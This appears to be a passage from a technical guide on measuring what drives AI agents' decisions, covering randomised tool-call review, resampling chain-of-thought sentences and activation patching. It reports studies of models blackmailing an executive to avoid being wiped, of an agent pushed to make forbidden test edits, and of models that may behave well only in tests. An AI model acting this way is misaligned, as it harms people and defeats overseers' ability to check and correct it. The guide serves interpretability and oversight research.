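An analyst who can't restore a run can randomise changes during new runs instead. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer-service agent. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the program chose at random, with equal probability, whether to execute the call directly or send it to another model for review. Because the choice didn't depend on anything about the agent, including its hidden state, reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind are comparable on average. The method doesn't require a saved environment or access to the model's internals.

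The estimate applies to a kind of decision rather than to one recorded run, and it depends on what happens later. A review may seem to achieve little if a later review would have caught the same mistake. Sawarni and colleagues therefore distinguish three effects: that of one review when later reviews remain random, that of one review without later reviews, and the gain from always reviewing a certain kind of call. Randomisation is enough to estimate the first, but the other two require a statistical model of how the effect varies with the agent's history.

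The researchers used that model and data from 2,280 randomised runs to predict the gains from nine review policies, then tested each policy in 456 further runs. For eight of the nine, the measured gain fell within the predicted 95% interval.

The method can also randomise a change to the text. In a coding test, the researchers sometimes followed a failed attempt with a message encouraging the agent to make forbidden edits to the tests. The message raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left.

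An effect can disappear when it is averaged over too broad a group. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing tool calls related to time and calculation changed the score by +1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which builds timestamps, the change was +6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). But the researchers looked at 49 overlapping groups and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, we would expect two or three of the intervals to exclude zero by chance, so the timestamp result needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

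## Replaying a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, sometimes hundreds of sentences long, before they answer or act. An analyst can restart the run at any of those sentences and measure how the decision changes. Reading the chain is a poor substitute for this measurement. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem in which a model checked its work twice in similar words. The first check made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second found a sign error in one point's position and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

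### Cutting the chain at a sentence

The basic procedure is short:

1. Split the chain into sentences and choose one, S.
2. Keep only the text before S, let the model continue to a decision, and repeat this many times.
3. Do the same with S left in place.
4. Compare the two distributions of decisions.

To replay a model's reasoning, the analyst has to be able to insert text into it and have the model continue from there. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the companies selling proprietary frontier models don't offer this through their public interfaces. Outside researchers therefore mostly use open models.

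Interrupting the chain after each sentence and forcing an immediate answer takes less compute than generating full continuations. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Thought Anchors* and found that forced answers can miss the sentence that matters most. In their example, the model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. At sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gives the right answer, 19. With full continuations, accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumps at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show the jump because the model has decided to do the conversion at that point but hasn't done it.

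Generating full continuations takes a lot of compute. The chains in that study averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence requires about 14,400 continuations for a chain of average length.

### Scoring a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence S_i by its counterfactual importance:

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers when S_i stays in the text. T_i is the sentence the model writes in place of S_i after the cut, and A′ is the answer that follows. The condition T_i ≉ S_i keeps only the continuations in which T_i differs in meaning from S_i. A separate model converts both sentences to vectors, and the sentences count as different if the similarity of their vectors is below the median for the dataset. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over answers a of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)),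 where p is the first distribution and q the second. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the refund agent pays in 90% of continuations that keep a sentence and in 60% of those where it writes something different. The sentence's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. A sentence that lowers the payment rate from 40% to 10% gets the same score, because the divergence doesn't distinguish between raising the rate and lowering it. The score becomes infinite if an answer appears only in continuations without the sentence, so in practice the analyst has to smooth the counts.

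Du and colleagues add two more objections. A shift between two wrong answers raises the score even if the probability of the right answer stays the same. And if the model nearly always writes the same sentence again, very few continuations pass the filter, so the estimate becomes unstable. They prefer the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It is the probability of the decision with the sentence in place minus its probability when the model continues from just before the sentence. The advantage is positive when the sentence makes the decision more likely and negative when it makes it less likely, and it can be calculated without the filter.

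The two scores measure different things. A strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer from any point in the chain. A step that works out part of the expression then has zero advantage, because the model would have produced it anyway, although a different step there might have led to a wrong answer. A filtered score can detect this dependence if there are enough differing continuations.

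Either way, a long chain involves hundreds of comparisons. With 100 continuations per side of each comparison and a decision probability near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points. Du and colleagues found that testing every step separately gave many false positives, and that the usual correction reduced sensitivity too much. They instead looked for lasting jumps in the probability along the chain, and called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have shifted the probability by more than 10 points. In a small Qwen3 model with its extended reasoning switched off, 1.8% of steps on mathematics problems met this criterion.

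### Testing a stated motive

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses continuations to test whether a model's stated motives drive its decisions. In the scenario, which Anthropic designed, a model works as an email assistant at a company. It reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

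The researchers collected 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. One model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as self-preservation, finding leverage or making a plan.

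All these kinds of sentence had similar basic importance scores. This could mean that they matter equally, but the score has a weakness that would produce the same pattern.

### When the model writes a deleted idea again

The filter on T_i checks only the first replacement sentence. If the deleted idea comes back three sentences later, the continuation still counts as one without that idea.

Suppose an idea in the refund agent's reasoning raises the chance of payment from 20% to 90%. After the analyst deletes the idea, the agent writes it again in 95% of continuations. The payment rate after deletion is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20%, or 86.5%. The measured effect is 3.5 points instead of 70, and an analyst who ran 100 continuations per side would usually miss it. This false negative is most likely for the ideas that the context supports most strongly.

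Macar and colleagues deal with this by deleting the idea repeatedly. After each cut, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they cut again at that sentence and resample from there. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. They then compute a stricter score, importance++, using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

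importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

In the refund example, the divergence is 0.006 when the idea is free to return and 1.36 when it stays away.

With this score, the kinds of sentence no longer looked alike, and planning sentences had higher importance. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes/no decision near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Inserting self-preservation sentences into the reasoning also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

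This is good evidence that the sentences have little effect on the decision, but much weaker evidence about whether self-preservation is a motive. The emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt, so resampling could not change anything the model had inferred from them. Testing the motive would require changing the emails. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not treat it as settling whether self-preservation plays a part.

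The very low scores may also reflect an outcome that was already close to certain, in which case no sentence at that point could have scored highly. Two sets of 100 draws from the same evenly split yes/no distribution have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance. Scores well below that suggest either that the averages pool many more continuations or that nearly all the continuations ended the same way.

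Conversely, the high score for planning sentences may be inflated. Importance++ selects continuations by what the model writes later, and that text depends on the decision the model is heading toward. For example, one planning sentence proposed an email making clear that the affair would come out. A continuation with no similar sentence is, almost by definition, one without blackmail. Some of the difference in outcome therefore comes from the selection, so importance++ can overstate the effect of sentences close to the action.

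### Handwritten and resampled replacements

Analysts can also replace a sentence in the model's reasoning or insert a new one. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many candidates from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

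Most off-policy insertions changed the final outcome very little. On-policy insertions had larger effects, including some that eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also checked the text immediately after each insertion, and found the following shares with no visible response:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
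| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

An off-policy sentence can understate influence because it doesn't connect to the reasoning around it. In one chain, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" while the model was considering the executive's passcode, and the model went on to discuss his keycard. In another, the sampled sentence "However, that's speculative" followed a guess that someone else might have the passcode, and the model switched to writing to the board. The second sentence came from the model, but it also objected to a particular idea. Some of the advantage of on-policy edits may come from their specificity, which a careful human editor could imitate. The mathematics column fits this explanation, since a handwritten correction to a calculation makes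 sense in almost any context.

Models seem able to ignore an edit without recognising it. Napa and colleagues edited half of the reasoning chains they gave to four open models and asked the models whether each chain had been changed. The models did no better than chance without a warning that edits were possible, and usually only modestly better with one. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they could often find it (42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions), but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. A model's failure to mention an edit therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit worked as intended.

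### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

A hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested whether such a hint still influences the answer through the written reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The model answered each version 100 times. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

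They then put the first sentence of that chain into the prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. Because this prompt didn't contain the hint, the hint could affect the continuations only through the transplanted text. This is the indirect effect defined earlier for the refund agent's note. To measure the direct effect, an analyst would put reasoning written without the hint into the prompt that contains the hint.

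The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted part got longer, usually gradually rather than at one sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common in hinted chains.

The rise alone doesn't show that the hint was responsible. The model will tend to favour B more strongly as more of any chain ending in B is kept, even if it wrote that chain without a hint. The missing control is a set of unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer. If their curves looked the same, the hint would be making such chains more common, not producing a special kind of reasoning. The gradual rise still matters because a search for single steps that shift the answer by 10 points could miss an influence spread over 50 sentences.

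When influences are this diffuse, studying many chains lightly may be better than studying a few intensively. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical apart from the name. They generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, sampled one continuation from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in refusal 99% of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between stereotypically Black female and White male names. That figure is correlational, so unlike the transplant it does not establish how much of the influence ran through the text.

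### Robustness to edited reasoning

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested seven kinds of edit, including false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, at five points in correct reasoning from nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing a sentence of doubt, although recovering could make the reasoning much longer. Paraphrasing the existing reasoning did the most consistent damage, even though it preserved the content. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style.

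The answers may still depend on the reasoning, despite these results. The model continued to reason after each edit, and it may have needed that reasoning to recover. The test was also not very sensitive. It used only problems that all nine models had solved, and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of eight continuations were correct. If an edit lowered the chance of a correct answer from 100% to 75% on every problem, the model would still count as robust on 89% of them.

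A single edit may also do little because the reasoning is redundant. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) first cut each chain of mathematical reasoning down to the part needed to reach the answer and dropped any step that gave the answer away. They then removed steps one after another for as long as the model could still answer correctly. With their best method of choosing what to remove, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps left after the first cut were enough, depending on the model and the problems. This shows that the retained steps are sufficient together, but a removed step may still have contributed in the original run, as one of two redundant causes can.

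Replacing all the reasoning just before an action can have a far larger effect. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that writes its reasoning before choosing an action. When they replaced all of this reasoning with an incorrect version and left the camera image unchanged, the model's navigation score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The model had to act without any further reasoning in which to correct the replaced text.

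The effect also depends on the task. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave science agents partial records of earlier runs, including the reasoning, tool calls and results. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a machine-learning predictor, one or two successful steps improved performance, while records of failed runs had little effect. In tasks such as identifying an unknown substance, only nearly complete successful records helped. Those records may have helped because they contained most of the solution, so this result reveals little about the effect of any particular step.

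### Influence that text replay misses

Replaying text detects no effect if every continuation leads to the same decision. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the answer typically becomes stable well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. After that, further sentences don't change the answer's probability. Bogdan and colleagues excluded this part of each chain, stopping once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

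Sometimes the prompt settles the answer before the reasoning starts. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. The cue raised agreement with that answer from 37% to 95% and lowered the share of reasoning chains with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. Someone who replayed only the cued chains would usually conclude, correctly, that no sentence mattered, but might then wrongly conclude that the decision depended on nothing in particular. Removing the cue shows that the decision depended on it. It also helps to report the probability of the decision at the first sentence, since an effect of zero means something different when that probability is 50% than when it is 100%.

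This problem is likely to grow as models improve. On the mathematics problems that Du and colleagues used, 25% of the smallest model's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step, compared with 39% for the largest of the three models. Switching on extended reasoning in the smallest model raised this share from 24% to 61%.

A hidden variable can also affect the decision without passing through the written reasoning, since the model can draw on the prompt directly when it answers. Sampling new sentences doesn't measure this direct effect, because it is present in both conditions being compared and cancels out. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for such cases by patching the activations at the reasoning tokens, and in some models this had almost no effect on the answer. They caution that the model may already have copied the relevant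 information to other positions, in which case the reasoning did matter but the patch came too late to show it.

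## How to patch activations

Unlike replay, activation patching can change a hidden variable without changing the text. It requires direct access to the network's activations, so most outside researchers need an open model they run themselves.

The method comes from mediation analysis, the study of how a cause acts through intermediate steps. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the text "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find which parts of the network produced this change, they kept the word "nurse" but gave one component the value it had taken under "man". This comparison is impossible in a drug trial, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it, but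 a model can process the same sentence both ways. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) used the same kind of swap under the name "interchange intervention".

### The procedure

Suppose the refund agent now decides at once, without writing a note, and the return period is 30 days.

1. Write two prompts that differ in the variable and in as little else as possible. In the clean prompt the customer bought the item 10 days ago, and in the corrupted prompt 50 days ago. Both should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up.
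2. Run the model on both prompts. Store the activations and record the logits of "pay" and "refuse".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. At one chosen layer and position, overwrite the activation with the stored clean one, and let the network compute everything after it as usual.
4. Record the new logits. Repeat for other layers and positions, and then for many more pairs of prompts.

This is denoising. For noising, run the clean prompt in step 3 and insert the corrupted activation.

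Let LD be the logit of "pay" minus the logit of "refuse". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use these two formulas:

effect = LD_patched − LD_corrupted

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 2 logits and the recovery is 2/3, or 0.67. Noising the same activation might lower LD only from 2 to 1.5, which is 17% of the gap. In that case, the activation is nearly enough to restore the payment, but the decision depends on it only slightly, presumably because other activations carry the same finding.

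Recovery can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the decision the other way. Both results are worth reporting as they are.

Two checks catch most programming errors. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) confirms that a run with no patch gives exactly the original probability. The second check is to replace the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position. This should reproduce the other prompt's output, because the later layers receive no other input.

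### A variable that is equal in both prompts stays hidden

Patching can reveal that a decision depends on a variable only if the variable's value differs between the two prompts. Suppose both customers are within the return period and the prompts differ only in the item's price. Patching then replaces each activation that carries the finding about the return period with one that carries the same finding. No patch will show that the finding matters, even if the decision depends on it entirely.

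Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give a real example. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each attention layer consists of several heads, which move information separately, and the researchers identified 26 heads that do most of this task. Among them are the "S-inhibition heads", which steer later heads away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on other prompts and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

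| What differed in the other prompt | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.55 |
| A longer opening, with the names the same distance apart | 3.57 |
| Random new names in the same pattern | 2.45 |
| The order of the first two names | −0.99 |
| Which of the two names comes up again | −3.16 |

These heads carry the repeated name and, more importantly, its relative position, but an analyst who tried only the longer opening would have concluded that they do nothing.

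Zhang and Nanda found the same sensitivity when they varied which word to corrupt. When they changed the second "John", patching single heads missed at least two of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first two names, most versions of the method found all three, but none found the S-inhibition heads. Both changes are valid, but they vary different information, so a researcher who uses only one will miss part of the mechanism.

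This problem is harder to spot when the hidden variable has no obvious counterpart in the text. An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves well only in tests might pair a prompt that looks like a test with one that looks like real use. If the model classes both as tests, the variable has the same value in each, and patching it will have no effect. It helps to check first, with a probe or by asking the model, that the two prompts differ in the variable.

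The two prompts in a pair can also differ in too many ways. Zhao warns that a patch may then restore the behaviour for an accidental reason. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes when exploring, and using a wide range of prompts that varies everything relevant when confirming a hypothesis. Several pairs with small differences are often more useful for studying a decision than one pair with large differences. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, uses one pair that changes the letter of the right answer and another that changes the answer's content.

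### What to put in place of the activation

When no matched prompt is available, researchers commonly use one of three substitutes. They can add Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key words and use the resulting run as the corrupted one, set an activation to zero, or replace an activation with its average over many prompts.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched prompts and found that the choice often changed the conclusions. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as the place where the model looks up the fact. With matched prompts the peak was barely visible, and across settings it was two to five times lower. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, matched prompts gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. On a task about which year comes later, the two methods picked out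 mostly different attention heads.

They attribute this to noise putting the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. On the task with Mary and John, the heads that copy the name normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With a matched corruption they attend just as strongly to the other name, but with noise they split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads after noise recovers only 0.49 of the gap, compared with 1.04 for matched prompts. The noise had also damaged something else, so these heads looked about half as important as they were.

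Replacing an activation with zero has a related problem. Later layers may rely on the activation's usual value as a constant, and removing it can do harm unrelated to the variable. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and used averages instead. Using an average removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what they share. The difference in results can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well removing one head at a time identifies backup heads. The method scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages, where 0.5 is chance.

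The one advantage of patching with zeros is that it can expose a dependence on information that never varies across the prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The program uses one connection only to find each token's position, which is the same for every input. Patching that connection from another input therefore has no effect, while setting it to zero breaks the program. However, zeros don't show what information the program depended on, because they remove everything the activation carried.

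For testing a particular hidden variable, a matched prompt is usually the best choice because it changes little else.

### Noising or denoising

Noising the factual run is closest to the definition of dependence used here, because it starts from the run that actually happened. Either direction of patching can have zero effect when the other doesn't, as in the earlier examples with redundant and joint causes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that, without further assumptions, the effect of patching a component in doesn't bound the effect of removing it, or vice versa.

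Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't help while "Peace" is still corrupted. In their experience, denoising tends to have low sensitivity and noising high sensitivity, and a narrower pair of prompts reduces both tendencies. The two directions take about the same amount of compute, so there is little reason to run only one.

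### Measuring the outcome

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference also roughly add up, and even a small one is visible. Components that raise the logits of both answers equally don't change the difference.

Its main weakness is that a patch can raise the score by damaging the network. In the refund example, a patch that only scrambles the network and leaves "pay" and "refuse" tied moves LD from −1 to 0, a recovery of 0.33. Reporting the two logits separately helps reveal such damage.

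How much a change in logits affects probability depends heavily on the starting point. One extra logit in favour of "pay" raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only to 99.3% when it starts at 98.2%. The patch that recovered 0.67 of the gap in logits recovers 0.76 of the gap in probability.

Zhang and Nanda found that researchers can miss components that work against the right answer if they measure a patch's effect by probability. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name. After the matched corruption, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 points. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the 2.7 needed to stand out from the other heads, though the head did stand out when measured by logit difference. With a stronger corruption, which left the right name at 0.05%, both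 heads stood out by logit difference but neither did by probability.

Investigators ultimately care about the sampled decision, but small effects are hard to detect from it. Suppose a patch lowers LD from 2 to 1.8, and the chance of payment from 88.1% to 85.8%. An investigator can see this change in the logits from one pair of runs, but would need about 3,500 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it from sampled decisions.

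If the decision is a fixed string of several tokens, such as a tool call, you can still avoid sampling. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and uses the difference between the two sums in place of LD. You need to sample when the model writes freely before deciding.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) patched activations from a model's step-by-step solution to a school mathematics problem, one at a time, into a run where the model was told to give only the answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. Luck could explain a figure that high, because a 100-token solution allows about 1,600 patches, and a 0.3% chance of success on each would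 produce a similar result. The success rate for single patches is more informative, and it ranged from 18% to 33% depending on the layer.

Random vectors of the same length also worked in 20.7% of the cases where a real patch had succeeded. This control also doesn't account for the two prompts differing in whether they told the model to show its steps. A patch may only have made the model start reasoning, and successful patches did often lead to written-out solutions. Activations from a solution to a different problem would be a better control, because they carry the instruction to reason but not the relevant content.

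To average over prompts, you can either divide the average effect by the average gap or average the percentages for each prompt, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a patch restores 2 logits of a 4-logit gap on one prompt and 0.3 logits of a 0.1-logit gap on another. The first method gives 56% and the second gives 175%. Wang and colleagues found that their 26 heads recover 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues re-evaluated those heads, they found the same kind of discrepancy between the two methods, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Other reasonable choices in the evaluation gave figures above 100% or below 0%.

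### Layers, heads, positions and paths

Analysts usually start by patching the residual stream at one layer and position. It contains everything the earlier layers have written there, so a patch has a good chance of changing the variable, and a sweep over layers and positions shows where the information is at each stage. Analysts can then patch the outputs of single heads or MLPs to find which ones wrote the information there. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each one separately takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. In larger models, researchers often save time by using gradients to estimate the effects of patches.

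Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that for windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the layers separately. The layers may do something together that none does alone, so a result from a window is weak evidence about any one layer in it. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying single layers first, and using windows only if the individual effects seem small.

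Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. To find out whether head A affects head B directly, rather than through other heads, Wang and colleagues developed path patching:

1. Run the original prompt and the changed prompt, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with A's output taken from the changed prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Save the input that B would receive.
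3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only B's input with the saved one, and let everything after B respond.

The change in the outcome is the effect of the path from A to B. Freezing the other heads serves the same purpose as holding the agent's note fixed in the refund example. The MLPs between A and B can still change, so "direct" here means without passing through another head.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to sets of paths. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, feeds a different input through all the others, and measures how much the output changes. They tested a standard explanation of how a small transformer repeats a phrase it has seen earlier. The explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect, and adding more paths raised this to 48.6%. They used the size of the error on each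 token and ignored its sign, because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel and make a poor explanation look good.

### A control for the patch itself

Any patch inserts a foreign activation, and that alone may disturb the model. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues try to correct for this when testing whether a model uses written reasoning. They run a prompt with reasoning and a prompt without it, and patch activations from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning. The drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer, with any rise counted as zero. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, usually averaging eight draws. They then calculate a score for each layer:

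CMI = (reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

CMI stands for "CoT Mediation Index", where CoT is chain of thought. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the CMI is 0.5. Negative scores count as zero, as do cases where both drops are tiny.

On 20 yes/no questions that require several steps, the average over layers and questions was low for all the models:

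| Model | Mean CMI | Active layers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that larger models don't necessarily rely more on written reasoning, and that training for reasoning may matter more than size. On 20 school mathematics problems, DialoGPT-large's scores ranged from 0, on five problems, to 0.868. On ten questions about common misconceptions, each tested with a true and a false answer, 17 of the 20 scores were exactly zero.

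The scores for the misconceptions don't measure the effect of reasoning, because the prompts "with reasoning" contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step." In the other two sets, the researchers supplied the reasoning, so the experiment tests whether a model uses reasoning it reads, and it may use its own differently. The entries for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

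The control has a more basic weakness. Both prompts begin with the same question, and activations in these models depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at the question's positions are the same in both runs. Control patches at those positions change nothing, which makes the control drop too small. Patches at the reasoning positions have a different problem, because the prompt without reasoning goes straight from the question to "Final answer:" and the answer. Matching positions by number therefore replaces the reasoning's activations with activations from the answer line. These may carry the answer, in which case the drop would be small even if the model had relied on the reasoning.

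Cutting negative effects to zero loses information too. Suppose the reasoning raises the answer's log-probability by 0.3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half. The answer depends on the reasoning on every question, but the clipped scores are 0.3 and 0, so the model appears to ignore the reasoning on half of them. Clipping also turns noise into an apparent effect. If the true effect is zero and the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1, the clipped scores average 0.04. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues count a layer as active in a model if its average score is positive. Because clipped scores can't be negative, one positive score among 20 questions is enough to meet that criterion.

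The CMI also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A drop of 0.002 with a control drop of zero scores 1, while a drop of 2 with a control drop of 1 scores 0.33. Reporting the two signed drops separately would avoid this.

A better placebo is to patch the same position with an activation from a prompt in which the variable has the same value. For the refund agent, that could be a prompt where the purchase was made 12 days ago instead of 10. If this patch changes the decision as much as the patch from the 50-day-old purchase does, the effect isn't due to the finding about the return period.

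## Why patching can miss a component that matters

If patching a component doesn't change the decision, the component may play no part in it, or something else in the network may have produced the same decision without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) borrows two terms from the philosophy of causation for the second possibility. Overdetermination, usually called redundancy in neural networks, means that several causes are active at once and each is sufficient. For example, a network may hold two copies of a variable, so that when one is patched, the other still produces the same decision. Preemption means that one cause produces the effect, and a backup takes over only if that cause fails. Self-repair is any change in later components that makes up for damage to an earlier one.

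Most experiments on this problem use ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on an unrelated prompt.

### The backup name movers

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output on the task with Mary and John. To check that they hadn't overlooked any similar heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the model still worked, and the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads were now writing the name. They labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers".

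*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this handover with a slightly different setup. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers repeated the ablation but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response had been limiting the drop. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

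An analyst who tested only the name movers would therefore have concluded that they hardly matter, even as a group. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 32 layers, and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways:

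- For the direct effect, they took the layer's output at the last position and multiplied it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. This gives the layer's own contribution to the answer, with everything else unchanged.
- For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt, let all later layers respond, and recorded the change in the logit. They repeated this with 15 other prompts, because single replacements gave noisy results.

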